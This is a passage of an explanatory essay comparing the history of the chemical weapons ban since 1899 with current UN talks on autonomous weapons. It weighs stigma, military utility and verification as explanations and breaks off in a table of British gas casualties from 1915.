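# What the record of the chemical weapons norm predicts for rules on autonomous weapons

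## Poison gas, autonomous weapons and the rules on each

Chemical weapons are toxic chemicals that armies or armed groups use to kill or injure people, along with the shells, bombs and sprayers that spread them. Almost every state now belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans them, yet governments have used poison gas in several wars since the first large attack in 1915. Autonomous weapons find and attack targets on their own once someone switches them on. No treaty deals with them specifically, and governments have been discussing since 2014 whether one should. The ban on chemical weapons has a history of more than a century, including failures, so it is an obvious source of evidence on whether a rule on autonomous weapons would hold.

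### What the chemicals do to the body

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the CWC, groups the agents by the damage they do, and its *What is a Chemical Weapon?* gives examples of each group. Choking agents such as chlorine injure the lungs, and the air sacs fill with fluid until the victim in effect drowns. Blister agents cause burns. The best known, sulfur mustard, is an oily substance that raises large blisters on the skin and damages the eyes and windpipe. It often blinds people and permanently harms the lungs, but it kills only a small share of those it injures.

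Nerve agents act faster and in far smaller doses. Sarin blocks acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that clears away a chemical messenger between nerve cells. The messenger builds up and overstimulates muscles and glands. The victim sweats, vomits and struggles to breathe, and a higher dose causes seizures and then paralysis, including of the heart and diaphragm.

Irritants, or riot control agents in treaty language, are a milder matter. CS, a common tear gas, makes the eyes stream and the throat tighten, and the effects fade soon after exposure ends. Under the CWC police may use it and soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. (There are also blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide, which stop cells from using oxygen.)

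Commanders care about how long a chemical stays on the ground as well as how well it kills. Sarin disappears fairly quickly, while VX, another nerve agent, remains for long periods, so troops could move through an area hit with sarin much sooner. *The History of Chemical Warfare*, a chapter in an online course on non-proliferation, treats every agent that armies adopted as a compromise between properties like these and ease of production and storage. Armies standardised so few of the many known poisons because they had to balance these requirements.

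Some of the chemicals used as weapons also have ordinary uses. Waterworks purify drinking water with chlorine, and the Islamic State put it into mortar rounds in Syria and Iraq. Under the CWC's general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A list of forbidden substances would have missed chlorine and any toxic chemicals invented later.

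### Three rules and a century of use

Governments wrote their main rules on gas in 1899, 1925 and 1993, and armies used gas after each one. The dates of use below come from the course chapter.

| Date | Rule | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Hague Declaration bans gas projectiles | |
| 1915–1918 | | First World War, from the German chlorine attack near Ypres onwards |
| 1921–1927 | | Spain and France against Berber rebels in the Rif, Morocco |
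| 1925 | Geneva Protocol bans use in war | |
| 1935–1936 | | Italy in Ethiopia |
| 1937–1943 | | Japan in China |
| 1962–1970 | | Egypt in Yemen's civil war, some 40 reported incidents |
| 1983–1988 | | Iraq against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds, with the first nerve agents in combat |
| 1993 | CWC opens for signature, in force from 1997 | |
| 2013–2018 | | Syrian government forces, and on a few occasions the Islamic State |
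| 2014 onwards | | Ukraine: repeated allegations that Russia uses irritant grenades, more of them since late 2023 |

Gas caused by far the most casualties in the first war on that list. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2018) estimates that it killed about 90,000 people from 1915 to 1918 and caused more than a million casualties in total.

The 1899 rule was narrow. Parties to the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases", and only in wars among themselves. If a state outside the agreement joined the fighting, the promise lapsed for everyone. At Ypres the Germans released chlorine from cylinders in their trenches rather than from projectiles. A companion chapter from the same course, *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*, describes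 this as circumvention of the declaration and notes that a separate, broader Hague convention of 1899 had banned poison and poisoned weapons altogether.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol dropped the wording about projectiles and covered any use of poisonous gas in war, but it left states free to make and store gas. Its parties also agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". The arms control scholar Jean Pascal Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads that phrase as making the agreement a contract. On his reading, if one side breaks it, the other may respond with gas, and it does not protect an enemy who never signed, a colony or an insurgent group. Many governments spelled out the right to retaliate in formal reservations when they joined. For much of the twentieth century, the written rule came close to a promise not to use gas first against other members.

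The CWC closed these gaps. Under Article I of the *CWC Treaty*, each state undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to prepare to use them, and it must destroy any that it has. One state's violation does not release the others. Unlike the 1925 text, the treaty also applies outside war, which matters for cases like the killing of Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, with VX in 2017, or the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England a year later.

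According to *Chemical Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), 193 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 7 July 2023, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile they had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes of agent from eight countries. Inspectors can only confirm the destruction of weapons that a government admits to having or that somebody else finds. Egypt, Israel and North Korea remain outside the treaty.

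### What makes a weapon autonomous

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Suppose a crew launches a small armed drone with instructions to search a ten-kilometre square for one hour and attack any tank. The drone's software picks out a shape in the camera image, classifies it as a tank and steers the drone into it. Nobody on the crew sees that vehicle before the drone hits it.

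People chose the area, the time limit and the kind of target there, but those choices do not change the classification. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, diplomats provisionally agreed that a system still qualifies if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, or if an army can also use it without killing, for instance to destroy equipment. The text had reached that form by December 2025, and it leaves room to exclude certain types of system later.

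If the drone instead sends its camera picture to an operator, who spots the tank and orders the strike, it is a remotely piloted drone. This is true even if an autopilot does all the flying, because the definition concerns only identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Unarmed software that sorts through thousands of aerial images and gives an officer a ranked list of suspected tanks only recommends targets. It also falls outside the definition as long as the officer really decides whether to attack, though how much thought that requires is disputed.

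Toxicity is a property of a substance, and a laboratory can identify sarin from a sample. Autonomy depends on how a decision was made, so a photograph of the wreck might not show whether a person or software chose to hit a tank. The drone and its warhead could be the same in both cases.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty under which 128 parties negotiate limits on particular weapons, deciding by consensus. The parties now discuss autonomous weapons, but no treaty specific to them exists. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the November 2026 conference ended with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the CCW expert group that wrote the draft definition to informal meetings in 2014 and a 2016 decision to make them formal.

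### Norm, law and taboo

A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what states may do. A law is a rule that legally binds states, either because they agreed to it or because long practice has made it binding on all. A taboo is a norm so strong that people consider breaking it shameful, whatever the military gain.

The three often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but the history of poison contains cases of each without the others. The Manusmrti, a foundation of Hindu law more than 2,000 years old, contains the earliest recorded prohibition on poison, and Christian and Islamic codes later set similar limits. These were norms and did not legally bind the enemy. The Christian and Islamic codes also covered only wars within the faith.

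By 1920 the position was nearly the reverse. The Hague rules banned gas shells, but when Britain asked a commission of military officers at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, about the use of gas in combat, the officers showed no special horror at gassing soldiers. Their answer, which Zanders quotes, was that gas was "a fundamentally cruel method of carrying on war", though no more so than certain other common methods, provided that armies used it only against combatants. They called its use against civilians "barbarous and inexcusable", so any taboo among them protected civilians.

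The 1925 Geneva Protocol appealed to both law and shame in its preamble. It said that gas warfare had been "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world", and that the ban should become part of international law, "binding alike the conscience and the practice of nations". Most countries and legal scholars now regard the Protocol as customary law, binding even on states that never ratified it.

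A lawyer can look for a gap in a ban's wording, as with gas released from cylinders when the ban covered only projectiles. Such a gap is much less useful against a taboo, because the shame comes from using gas, however it is delivered. A court or treaty body needs a definition and proof to enforce a rule, while people can feel disgust without either and can be wrong about the facts. A single violation does not refute any of the three, just as speed limits remain law when drivers speed. Damage would take the form of norm erosion, meaning that violations become more frequent or more open, other states respond more weakly, or governments start to dispute the rule itself.

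Some law already covers autonomous weapons, because the general law of war applies to every weapon. The Geneva draft restates that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and keep civilian harm proportionate, whatever technology they use. A norm specific to autonomous weapons is harder to find. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a wire report from Geneva, counted around 100 countries in favour of legally binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. Support from a majority of the treaty's members is some evidence of what states expect, but it is still well short of a shared expectation when the objectors include some of the states most likely to field the weapons.

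### Reasoning from one case

The simplest way to make a prediction from the chemical record is to compare the conditions behind the rule against gas with those for autonomous weapons. The conditions that plausibly made the gas rule work, where it did work, include fear that an enemy would reply in kind, the limited usefulness of gas to armies with better options, an old revulsion at poison, a definition that is hard to dodge, and stockpiles that inspectors can count. Each may be present, absent or weaker for autonomous weapons. If the important ones carry over, a similar rule has a fair chance of working; otherwise the chemical ban is a poor precedent.

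Armies in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. Perhaps they feared retaliation, thought gas would gain them little, or found it repugnant. The course chapter credits a balance of terror and national civil defence preparations, "among several factors". Each explanation predicts that armies would not use gas, so the outcome cannot show which is right. A single case can fit several explanations that may give completely different predictions about the next weapon.

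Breaking the chemical weapons case into episodes helps a little, but a single episode can support several explanations. Gas was often used against people who could not respond in kind, as in the Rif, which suggests that fear of retaliation restrained its use elsewhere. But the Rif rebels were also colonial subjects, whom the law of the time did not protect and whom European opinion may not have counted in the "civilized world", so the episode also supports explanations based on law and on the limits of moral concern.

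Dates are better for ruling out causes than for establishing them. The OPCW began work in 1997, so inspection cannot explain restraint in 1944, though it may help explain restraint since 1997. Other conditions may be results of the ban as much as causes of it. An army that expects never to use gas has little reason to develop better gas, so after some decades gas will look useless partly because of that lack of development.

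It is also unclear which moment in the history of chemical weapons matches the present one. In 1899 governments banned a weapon that no army had yet used on a large scale, and the ban failed at its first test. By 1925 they were banning one that had injured a million people. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflicts but not widely deployed, which so far puts autonomous weapons between the 1899 ban and the large-scale use of gas in 1915.

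Finally, the prediction depends on which past weapon one chooses as the precedent. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–1922, the five main powers considered several new weapons. They signed a convention against chemical warfare, which never took effect because France refused to ratify it over its provisions on submarines. The conference's sub-committee on aircraft concluded that it was impossible to prohibit aeroplanes in war or to limit their numbers effectively. Someone who took aircraft as the precedent for autonomous weapons would start with a very different expectation, and the method itself does not show that gas is the better match.

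## Three explanations of the chemical record and what each predicts

The Hague conference of 1899 banned two new ways of attacking people, shells filled with gas and explosives dropped from balloons. The delegates expected more accurate airships soon, so they limited the balloon ban to five years. A second conference renewed it in 1907, but the law professor Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, lists France, Germany, Japan and Russia among the states that did not ratify the renewal. In the First World War the main belligerents gassed each other's soldiers and bombed each other's cities. Afterwards governments strengthened the gas ban but ignored the ban on bombing from the air.

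Scholars explain the survival of the gas ban in three ways, each of which also accounts for the failure to ban bombing from aircraft. The stigma view is that people already thought poison shameful, but not aircraft. The utility view is that aircraft help armies win while gas mostly does not, and that armies also fear retaliation in kind if they use gas. The verification view is that states keep to a limit when they can detect one another's violations. When the United States proposed abolishing bombers at the disarmament conference of 1932–1934, some governments worried that civil aviation would undermine the ban.

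More than one of these explanations may be true, but they lead to different forecasts for autonomous weapons and different views of what would make a treaty worth having.

### Stigma

When President Obama warned the Syrian government that using chemical weapons would have consequences, the civil war there had already killed an estimated 60,000 people. In *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, the hosts of the history programme BackStory asked Richard Price why gas was a red line when those deaths by other means had not been. Price is a political scientist at the University of British Columbia and the best-known advocate of the stigma view.

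*A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) uses a method from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogy traces how a moral belief formed through accidents and struggles for power, without assuming that the belief's current purpose explains its origin. So the reasons people give today for hating gas may have little to do with why governments first banned it.

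Price starts with poison. The delegates of 1899 agreed on their general ban on poison without controversy or any real discussion, and by then nobody thought the rule needed a reason. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century jurist, had argued that poison made war deadlier and gave neither side an advantage. A 1968 study for the US government traced the rule to medieval monarchs, whose rivals often had them poisoned at meals.

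Price's own explanation, according to *Poison Weapons Taboo*, is also about rulers, who wanted to exclude "an indefensible weapon from the contestation of power". A servant with poison could kill a king whom no army could reach. The political scientist Michael Mandelbaum has suggested instead that humans inherit an aversion to toxic substances because it helped their ancestors survive, but Price rejects this. The disagreement matters for autonomous weapons because nobody inherits an aversion to targeting software, but if people in authority created the taboo on poison, people could create one on autonomous weapons too.

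The ban then benefited from luck, because gas shells did not exist when the delegates agreed to it in 1899. Bunk's essay *The International Chemical Weapons Taboo* argues that the delegates did not treat the ban as very important because no country was yet giving up anything it valued. Alfred Mahan, an American delegate, objected that nobody could yet prove the shells inhumane, and the United States rejected the ban at both Hague conferences. Even so, a member of the American commission noticed a tendency "to attach odium" to its position, so refusing to condemn gas was already slightly embarrassing sixteen years before the gas attack at Ypres.

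Although this promise demanded little when states made it, it mattered later because it put gas in a category of its own before soldiers could get used to it. When German troops released chlorine in 1915, their enemies could accuse them of breaking a rule as well as of cruelty, and both sides used the declaration in their propaganda. Price observes that throughout the debate, people who called gas cruel rarely compared its effects with those of high explosive, while opponents of a ban did.

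After the war, giving up gas became part of being a civilised state, and the Geneva Protocol's preamble uses that language. Price treats this as a matter of power as well as morals. If gas was unfit for wars among civilised nations, a colonial army could justify using it by deciding that its enemy was not one of them. *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, the 1997 book that grew out of Price's article, follows the idea from Italy's invasion of Ethiopia to the Iran–Iraq war and discusses the label "poor man's bomb". Although industrial states had invented modern gas warfare, using it came to mark a country as backward.

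Finally, past restraint became a reason for further restraint. During a US Senate committee's work on Iraq, someone remarked that chemical weapons must be reprehensible since even Hitler had not used them in battle. Nobody present knew why Germany had held back. Price accepts that armies had several motives for restraint in the Second World War and attributes much of it to luck. Whatever the motives, later governments could point to that restraint as a tradition.

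The taboo could also affect a war before any commander had to decide whether to use gas. Price argues that the legal restraints partly explain why Germany gave chemical weapons low priority in its allocations.

Campaigners use this kind of history to attach a new rule to one that people already accept, so that the old rule's authority carries over. In his later work on landmines, Price calls this grafting. Delegates in 1899 condemned bullets that expand in the body partly because these resembled the exploding bullets that governments had banned in 1868. In the 1990s, the campaign against blinding lasers strongly linked them to chemical warfare. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2013 essay against a ban, the law professors Anderson and Waxman see grafting in the campaign against autonomous weapons too. On their reading, campaigners learned from the landmine ban to treat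 a weapon as inherently wrong if no human aims it at the moment of firing.

Campaigners for a treaty have little choice but to rely on the stigma view. Some of the most likely users oppose binding rules, so a treaty that depended on their military interests would fail, but stigma might change what governments want. The stigma view also gives campaigners a reason to act early. The 1899 ban was easy to get because nobody had the weapon, and people could still appeal to the ban after it failed.

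The weakness of this argument is that Price's account depends so heavily on chance. In his account, the taboo needed an ancient rule against poison, a conference that banned gas weapons before they existed, and a world war in which armies in Europe left their gas in storage. This shows that such a taboo can develop, but not how likely it is to happen again. Bunk writes that people condemned nearly every new weapon from the crossbow onwards and then gradually accepted it.

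Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* explains that the rule most people have in mind for autonomous weapons is a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over force, rather than a ban on a category of weapon. Shame probably attaches less easily to supervising a permitted weapon too loosely than to using a banned one.

Within those limits, the stigma view predicts that if most states adopt a rule linking autonomous killing to something people already condemn, the rule should affect even the armies of states that don't join. Those armies would hide such attacks, deny them, or claim that a person had chosen the target, and over time they would order fewer of the weapons. Evidence against the view would be armies using autonomous weapons openly, advertising the results to buyers, and losing no standing with the governments that had signed. Denial without a fall in orders would be weaker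 evidence for the view, because a government that feared only sanctions would also deny such attacks.

### Utility and the fear of reply

M. W. Royse stated the opposing idea in a 1928 book on aerial bombardment, writing that a weapon will be "restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its ...". Price quotes the line as a rival to his own explanation.

Watts tests something like Royse's rule against the record of about a dozen kinds of weapon, from the crossbow to nuclear bombs, and concludes that effectiveness may be the most important factor in whether states will accept limits. He counts a weapon as effective if it can reach enemies whom other weapons cannot, or if it can win wars. Aircraft and submarines could reach such enemies, and states consistently refused to restrict the machines themselves, arguing instead about which targets the machines should be allowed to attack.

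His best comparison is between gas and incendiary weapons such as flamethrowers. Both can reach soldiers in trenches and bunkers, and both cause terrible suffering. Gas costs more, takes longer to work, lingers, and can blow back on the army that released it. Governments have banned chemical weapons completely, whereas the protocol on incendiaries mostly limits their use near civilians and leaves armies free to use them on enemy soldiers. If governments banned weapons for their cruelty, they should have treated these two alike. Price could answer that fire lacks poison's long history of condemnation, so the comparison weakens the idea that governments respond to suffering more than it weakens Price's own explanation.

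The military historian Bret Devereaux explains in more detail why gas disappoints the best-equipped armies. In ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), a post on his blog, he argues that chemical weapons "don't work, at least within our modern tactical systems". He wants to correct the story he learned at school, that nations banned gas after the First World War because it was too horrible. Modern firepower can destroy any fixed line that an enemy can find, so a competent army hides, moves to a new hiding place once it has given itself away, and attacks by manoeuvre. Gas still works against troops in fixed positions, but an army that fights by manoeuvre has few uses for it.

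On this argument, the powerful states gave up very little. A ban under which the strongest members lose almost nothing will last a long time and look like a moral achievement. The argument also implies that gas should tempt armies that still fight from fixed positions or face enemies who do.

Fear of retaliation can keep an army from using a weapon even when the weapon is useful. Suppose two armies both have gas. If one uses it, it gains an advantage for a few days, until the other responds in kind. Both then fight in masks and heavy suits and move more slowly, and neither is ahead. An army that expects this will not use gas first. Vattel reasoned the same way about poison, arguing that it makes war deadlier without helping either side. States wrote this threat of retaliation into law through their reservations to the Geneva Protocol.

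The utility and retaliation explanations make different predictions when the enemy cannot reply in kind, as in the Rif. An army that thought gas useless would not use it there either, but one deterred only by retaliation might. The writer Zach Dorfman, interviewed for Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018), found that such cases became the pattern. After 1918 he saw no more gas use between great powers, and "the weaker you were, the more likely that another state would use chemical weapons". But Price's account of who counted as civilised also fits many of these victims.

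Several writers have used arguments of this kind to predict that a ban on autonomous weapons will fail. Anderson and Waxman observe that armies tend to copy any weapon that greatly helps one side, and that legal bans on such weapons often wear away, as they did for submarines and military aircraft. But they say the ban on poison gas has survived "with very considerable effectiveness", and they do not attribute this to gas being useless or offer any other theory of the chemical record. Their case against a ban rests more on what is particular to autonomy.

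Anderson and Waxman expect armies to adopt autonomy in small steps, because each step solves a practical problem. Aircraft and missiles move too fast for human reactions. An enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely controlled weapon, and one solution is to let the weapon complete its mission without the link. No single step looks like the point at which a machine takes over, so they think states will not agree on where to draw the line. The states most likely to build the weapons will be the least interested in a treaty, and cheating will be hard to detect when the technology also has civilian uses. They also argue on moral grounds that autonomous weapons might one day spare more civilians than human soldiers do, and that a ban on development would prevent anyone from finding out. They want states to build up shared standards through their own legal reviews of weapons.

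Watts adds several other traits that affect whether a weapon is restricted. States have sometimes accepted limits on weapons they had not yet deployed, though he calls that link tenuous. They are readier to ban weapons whose wounds field hospitals cannot treat. Soldiers are also more likely to resist weapons with no familiar predecessor. Autonomous weapons have only some of these traits. They are fairly new, but many would kill with ordinary explosives, and surgeons already know how to treat those wounds. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied all the criteria and judged a specific rule or a pre-emptive ban unlikely in the immediate future. He put the most stress on uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be. This fits poorly with Royse's rule, which concerns weapons whose value armies already know. States may also keep a weapon because they cannot yet tell what they would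 be giving up.

Casey-Maslen (2021), in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, called a ban "destined to fail" because most major military powers were determined to have the weapons. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, claims more generally that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

Some bans are hard for the utility view to explain. The bullets that governments banned in 1868 had real military value. Many armies had landmines in service when most governments gave them up in 1997, although the United States, Russia and China did not join the ban. A defender can reply that landmines were not valuable enough to the states that signed. That may be right, but if the only evidence that a weapon lacked value is that states agreed to ban it, no case could disprove Royse's rule. Testing the rule requires judging a weapon's usefulness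 before looking at what happened to the ban.

This explanation predicts that the main military powers will stay out of any treaty with real limits, or will join one that forbids only weapons they do not want, such as those too unreliable to use near their own troops. The retaliation argument is less reassuring than it was for gas. Masks and suits slowed both armies, so neither wanted a gas war. If autonomous weapons react faster than a person can, an army without them may lose to one that has them, and the threat of a reply in kind gives each side a reason to buy more. Restraint could still come from a shared fear of accidents. It could also come from the spread of cheap drones, because even a weak opponent might be able to reply in kind, which was seldom true of gas.

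A clear counterexample would be a leading army giving up an autonomous weapon its own commanders rated highly, and keeping to that decision in a war that was going badly. A treaty signed in peacetime would be much weaker evidence.

### Verification

Inspectors play little part in either argument so far. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree not to arm, when doing so would often produce the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman regard this as incomplete, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors look. They argue that the real difficulty is that inspectors would also see other things.

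Their model has two states. One could build a new weapon in secret, and the other offers it concessions to refrain. In each period, trying to build costs k and succeeds with probability λ. The other state notices an attempt with probability τ. Call S the total value that the two states save by having a deal instead of an arms race or a war, and call G what the builder gains from a finished weapon compared with being caught and losing the deal. The factor δ, a little below one, discounts the future. A deal without inspectors can work if and only if

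δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from trying minus the cost. On the left, S is the most the other state can offer for good behaviour, and so the most it can take away. The bracket is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because spies notice an unfinished attempt or because the weapon is finished, which the model assumes becomes public immediately.

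The result depends heavily on how likely an attempt is to succeed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1, with no discount. If an attempt succeeds one time in ten, the temptation is 2, and spies need to notice only about 11% of attempts. If it succeeds three times in ten, the temptation rises to 8, and they must notice about 71%. A weapon that a state can finish quickly therefore needs much closer watching. This would make a limit on autonomy harder to maintain if the last step from a remotely piloted drone to an autonomous one can be a software change. The model may even be too optimistic here, because a state could keep a finished autonomous mode secret.

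When spying is too weak, the builder can admit inspectors, which raises τ. If inspections revealed only whether the builder was complying, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation. In practice they may also reveal where a base is vulnerable or how good its other weapons are, and the inspecting state could then gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that they endanger the inspected state, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

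Coe and Vaynman find this problem in different settings. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because its government believed that the United States would use the information to help overthrow it. Between the wars, Britain and France could not agree on inspections of land and air forces, but the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count without the owner's consent. During the Cold War, most arms control agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

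The model excludes the case in which a state would not want the weapon even without a deal, because there would then be nothing to negotiate. Devereaux describes this situation for gas in the strongest armies. The verification view therefore explains restraint only over weapons that somebody wants.

Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain which technologies create the problem. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. Battleships look nothing like cargo ships, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Nuclear technology is important but confined to a few special sites, while aircraft are everywhere. States need more inspection when a technology is hard to distinguish, and each inspection reveals more when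 the technology is deeply integrated.

Together the variables produce four situations. Vaynman and Volpe check these against 24 military technologies, which they count as 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

- Easy to distinguish and not widely used: two cases, including long-range rockets after 1970, when missiles went into silos and civilian launchers stayed on open pads. The superpowers reached limits in both cases.
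- Hard to distinguish and not widely used: six cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Deals are possible if states accept close inspection.
- Easy to distinguish and widely used: sixteen cases, most of them conventional weapons. States relied on their own intelligence or kept inspections narrow.
- Hard to distinguish and widely used: five cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

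Chemical technology is unusual because factories everywhere use toxic chemicals, yet armies kept gas in specialised units with narrow missions. A weapons plant can therefore look like an ordinary factory, but an inspector looking for nerve agent learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Trade secrets were the more pressing worry, and during the CWC negotiations the chemical industry pushed for limits on what inspectors could see.

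The theory also explains the 1925 Protocol, which had no inspectors. The Protocol banned only use in war, which an enemy was likely to notice.

Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone. The only evidence that a system is military may be in its code, and armies and companies will both use the technology so widely that no government will want outsiders to read that code. Trabucco similarly contrasts chemical stocks, which inspectors could count and destroy, with algorithms, which leave few physical traces. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate what armies do with such technologies instead of what they possess, but admit that states could then respond only after the harm has happened.

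The suggestion is of limited help with autonomous weapons, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether software or a soldier picked the target. A rule against any drone strike inside a city would only require observers to see the strikes, but it would give up much of what campaigners want.

The five dead-zone cases include one treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons and has no inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe count it in their favour because its verification problems made it a flawed agreement. That description is fair, but counting the treaty as support makes the theory hard to refute, since having no treaty would count as support too. Vaynman and Volpe, like Coe and Vaynman, also mainly explain whether states reach an agreement. The stronger claim, that only verifiable rules last, extends their reasoning to the years after signature.

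For autonomous weapons, the verification view predicts that states will not agree to limit possession, or will sign limits and then suspect one another of cheating. A few visible restrictions might survive, such as bans on use in certain places or against certain targets. The forecast would change if engineers found a way to confirm that a person had approved each strike without exposing the rest of the system. If states then agreed to limits, that would support the view, which treats verification as decisive. It would be strong evidence against the view if rival powers kept a rule on autonomous weapons for years despite having strong military reasons to cheat and no way to see inside each other's systems.

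The three views give different answers to a number of factual questions about gas and about autonomous weapons.

| Question | Stigma | Utility and retaliation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did armies use gas in 1915 and mostly hold back in 1939–1945? | The intervening condemnation made first use shameful and left armies less prepared | Gas gave mobile armies little, and the enemy could reply | Use was visible to the victim, so the rule needed no inspectors |
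| What if autonomous weapons prove very useful? | A rule is harder to win but can still hold | The main users reject it or break it | Cheating pays more, so the rule needs closer checks |
| What do repeated gas attacks do to the ban? | Little, while users deny them and others condemn them | Little, while strong armies do not want gas | Most harm where inspectors lack access |
| What if nobody can inspect the software? | A setback, but not fatal | Matters little if armies want the weapon anyway | No lasting limit on possession |
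| What if nobody can prove who or what chose the target? | Violators escape shame | Threats of reply lose force | Even a limit on use fails |
| What if the definition is vague? | Shame has no clear object | Armies that want the weapon use the gaps | Inspectors cannot tell what to look for |
| What if autonomous killing repels people less than poison does? | A serious blow | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
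| What if the main military powers stay out of a treaty? | It can still change their conduct over time | It changes little | It changes little, since outsiders accept no checks |

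## Why gas was used in 1915 and mostly not in the Second World War

Germany entered the First World War as a party to the 1899 ban on gas shells, and less than nine months later its troops released chlorine at Ypres. It entered the Second World War as a party to the broader Geneva Protocol. It accumulated about 70,000 tons of chemical agents during that war, including nerve agents that no other country had, yet it never launched a gas offensive against the British, American or Soviet armies. A good explanation of the ban has to fit both decisions, as well as the large-scale use of gas by Italy and Japan in the 1930s.

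### From the 1899 Declaration to Ypres

Alfred Mahan, the American delegate who opposed the ban on gas shells, thought the ban inconsistent as well as premature. People had once condemned firearms and torpedoes in the same terms, he argued, but armies and navies now used both without scruple. He saw no logic in being squeamish about gas when everyone accepted sinking an ironclad at midnight and drowning four or five hundred men. Richard van Pelt, who writes about the war for an Oregon heritage centre, reprints Mahan's reasons.

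The wording of the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* left room for some shells as well as cylinders. In October 1914 German gunners fired 3,000 shells at French troops at Neuve-Chapelle. The shells held shrapnel bullets as well as an irritant powder, so spreading gas was not their "sole object", as the ban required. The French apparently noticed nothing unusual. The declaration would in any case have stopped applying by April 1917, when the United States, which had never agreed to it, joined the war.

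SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history from the Stockholm peace research institute, gives a practical reason for the cylinders at Ypres. By the winter of 1914 trenches ran from Switzerland to the sea, the German army had nearly exhausted its pre-war explosives, and the naval blockade had cut off nitrates from Chile. Chemical manufacturers proposed gas, which could reach men whom shells could not. The high command first planned to put the gas in artillery shells, but shells were scarce and it doubted that they could cover a large enough area. The chemist Fritz Haber then suggested letting the wind carry chlorine from cylinders. If this account is right, the declaration's use of the word "projectiles" did little to shape the attack, and the gap it left was merely convenient afterwards.

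Fear of retaliation was already influencing the British. That winter, chemists at Imperial College in London offered the army an irritant for clearing dugouts. The British did not consider it poisonous enough to break the Hague rules, but they turned it down because the Germans might copy them. The German command chose to use gas a few months later, and SIPRI doubts that it expected its enemies to be unable to retaliate. Chlorine is simple to make, and Allied factories were already producing some. More probably the command regarded Ypres as a field trial and expected little from it. It refused the local commanders' requests for extra ammunition and reserves to exploit a success.

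On 22 April 1915 German troops released 150 tons of chlorine, killing at least 1,000 people and injuring 4,000, according to *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* by Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues. The Allies decided within weeks to reply in kind, and the British did so at Loos in September. *Defence of Use of Gas*, a June 1915 cable report on Papers Past, summarises a semi-official German defence published in the Cologne Gazette. The newspaper argued that the Hague rules aimed to prevent unnecessary cruelty, and that sending "stupefying gases" through the air was no worse than flooding an enemy out of a position, which armies had always been free to do. So the side that started gas warfare was already claiming to have respected the purpose of the rule, which fits the stigma view better than the idea that the rule meant nothing.

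### Wind, masks and the casualty count

At Loos, gas helped British infantry take the forward German positions along 12 kilometres of front. Much of it also blew back, injuring about 2,500 British soldiers, ten of them fatally. Local commanders considered the experiment a failure because their trenches had been filled with unreliable and dangerous equipment, and because they had to rely on a meteorologist to tell them at the last moment when the attack could start.

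Masks did more lasting damage to the idea of breaking through with gas. Gas was supposed to disable the riflemen and machine-gunners guarding the barbed wire so that infantry could cross it, but a gunner in a good mask could stay at his post. By mid-1916 both sides had reasonably good masks, and an attacker needed very high concentrations to overcome them, preferably at night, when the cloud stayed close to the ground. That required the right wind, which nobody could count on when a large offensive was due to begin. More and more gas attacks were therefore made without infantry, simply to wear the enemy down.

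The British medical records, which SIPRI reproduces, show the effect on casualties.

| Year | British battle casualties in France | From gas | Gas share | Gas deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 304,406 | 12,792 | 4.2% | 307 |
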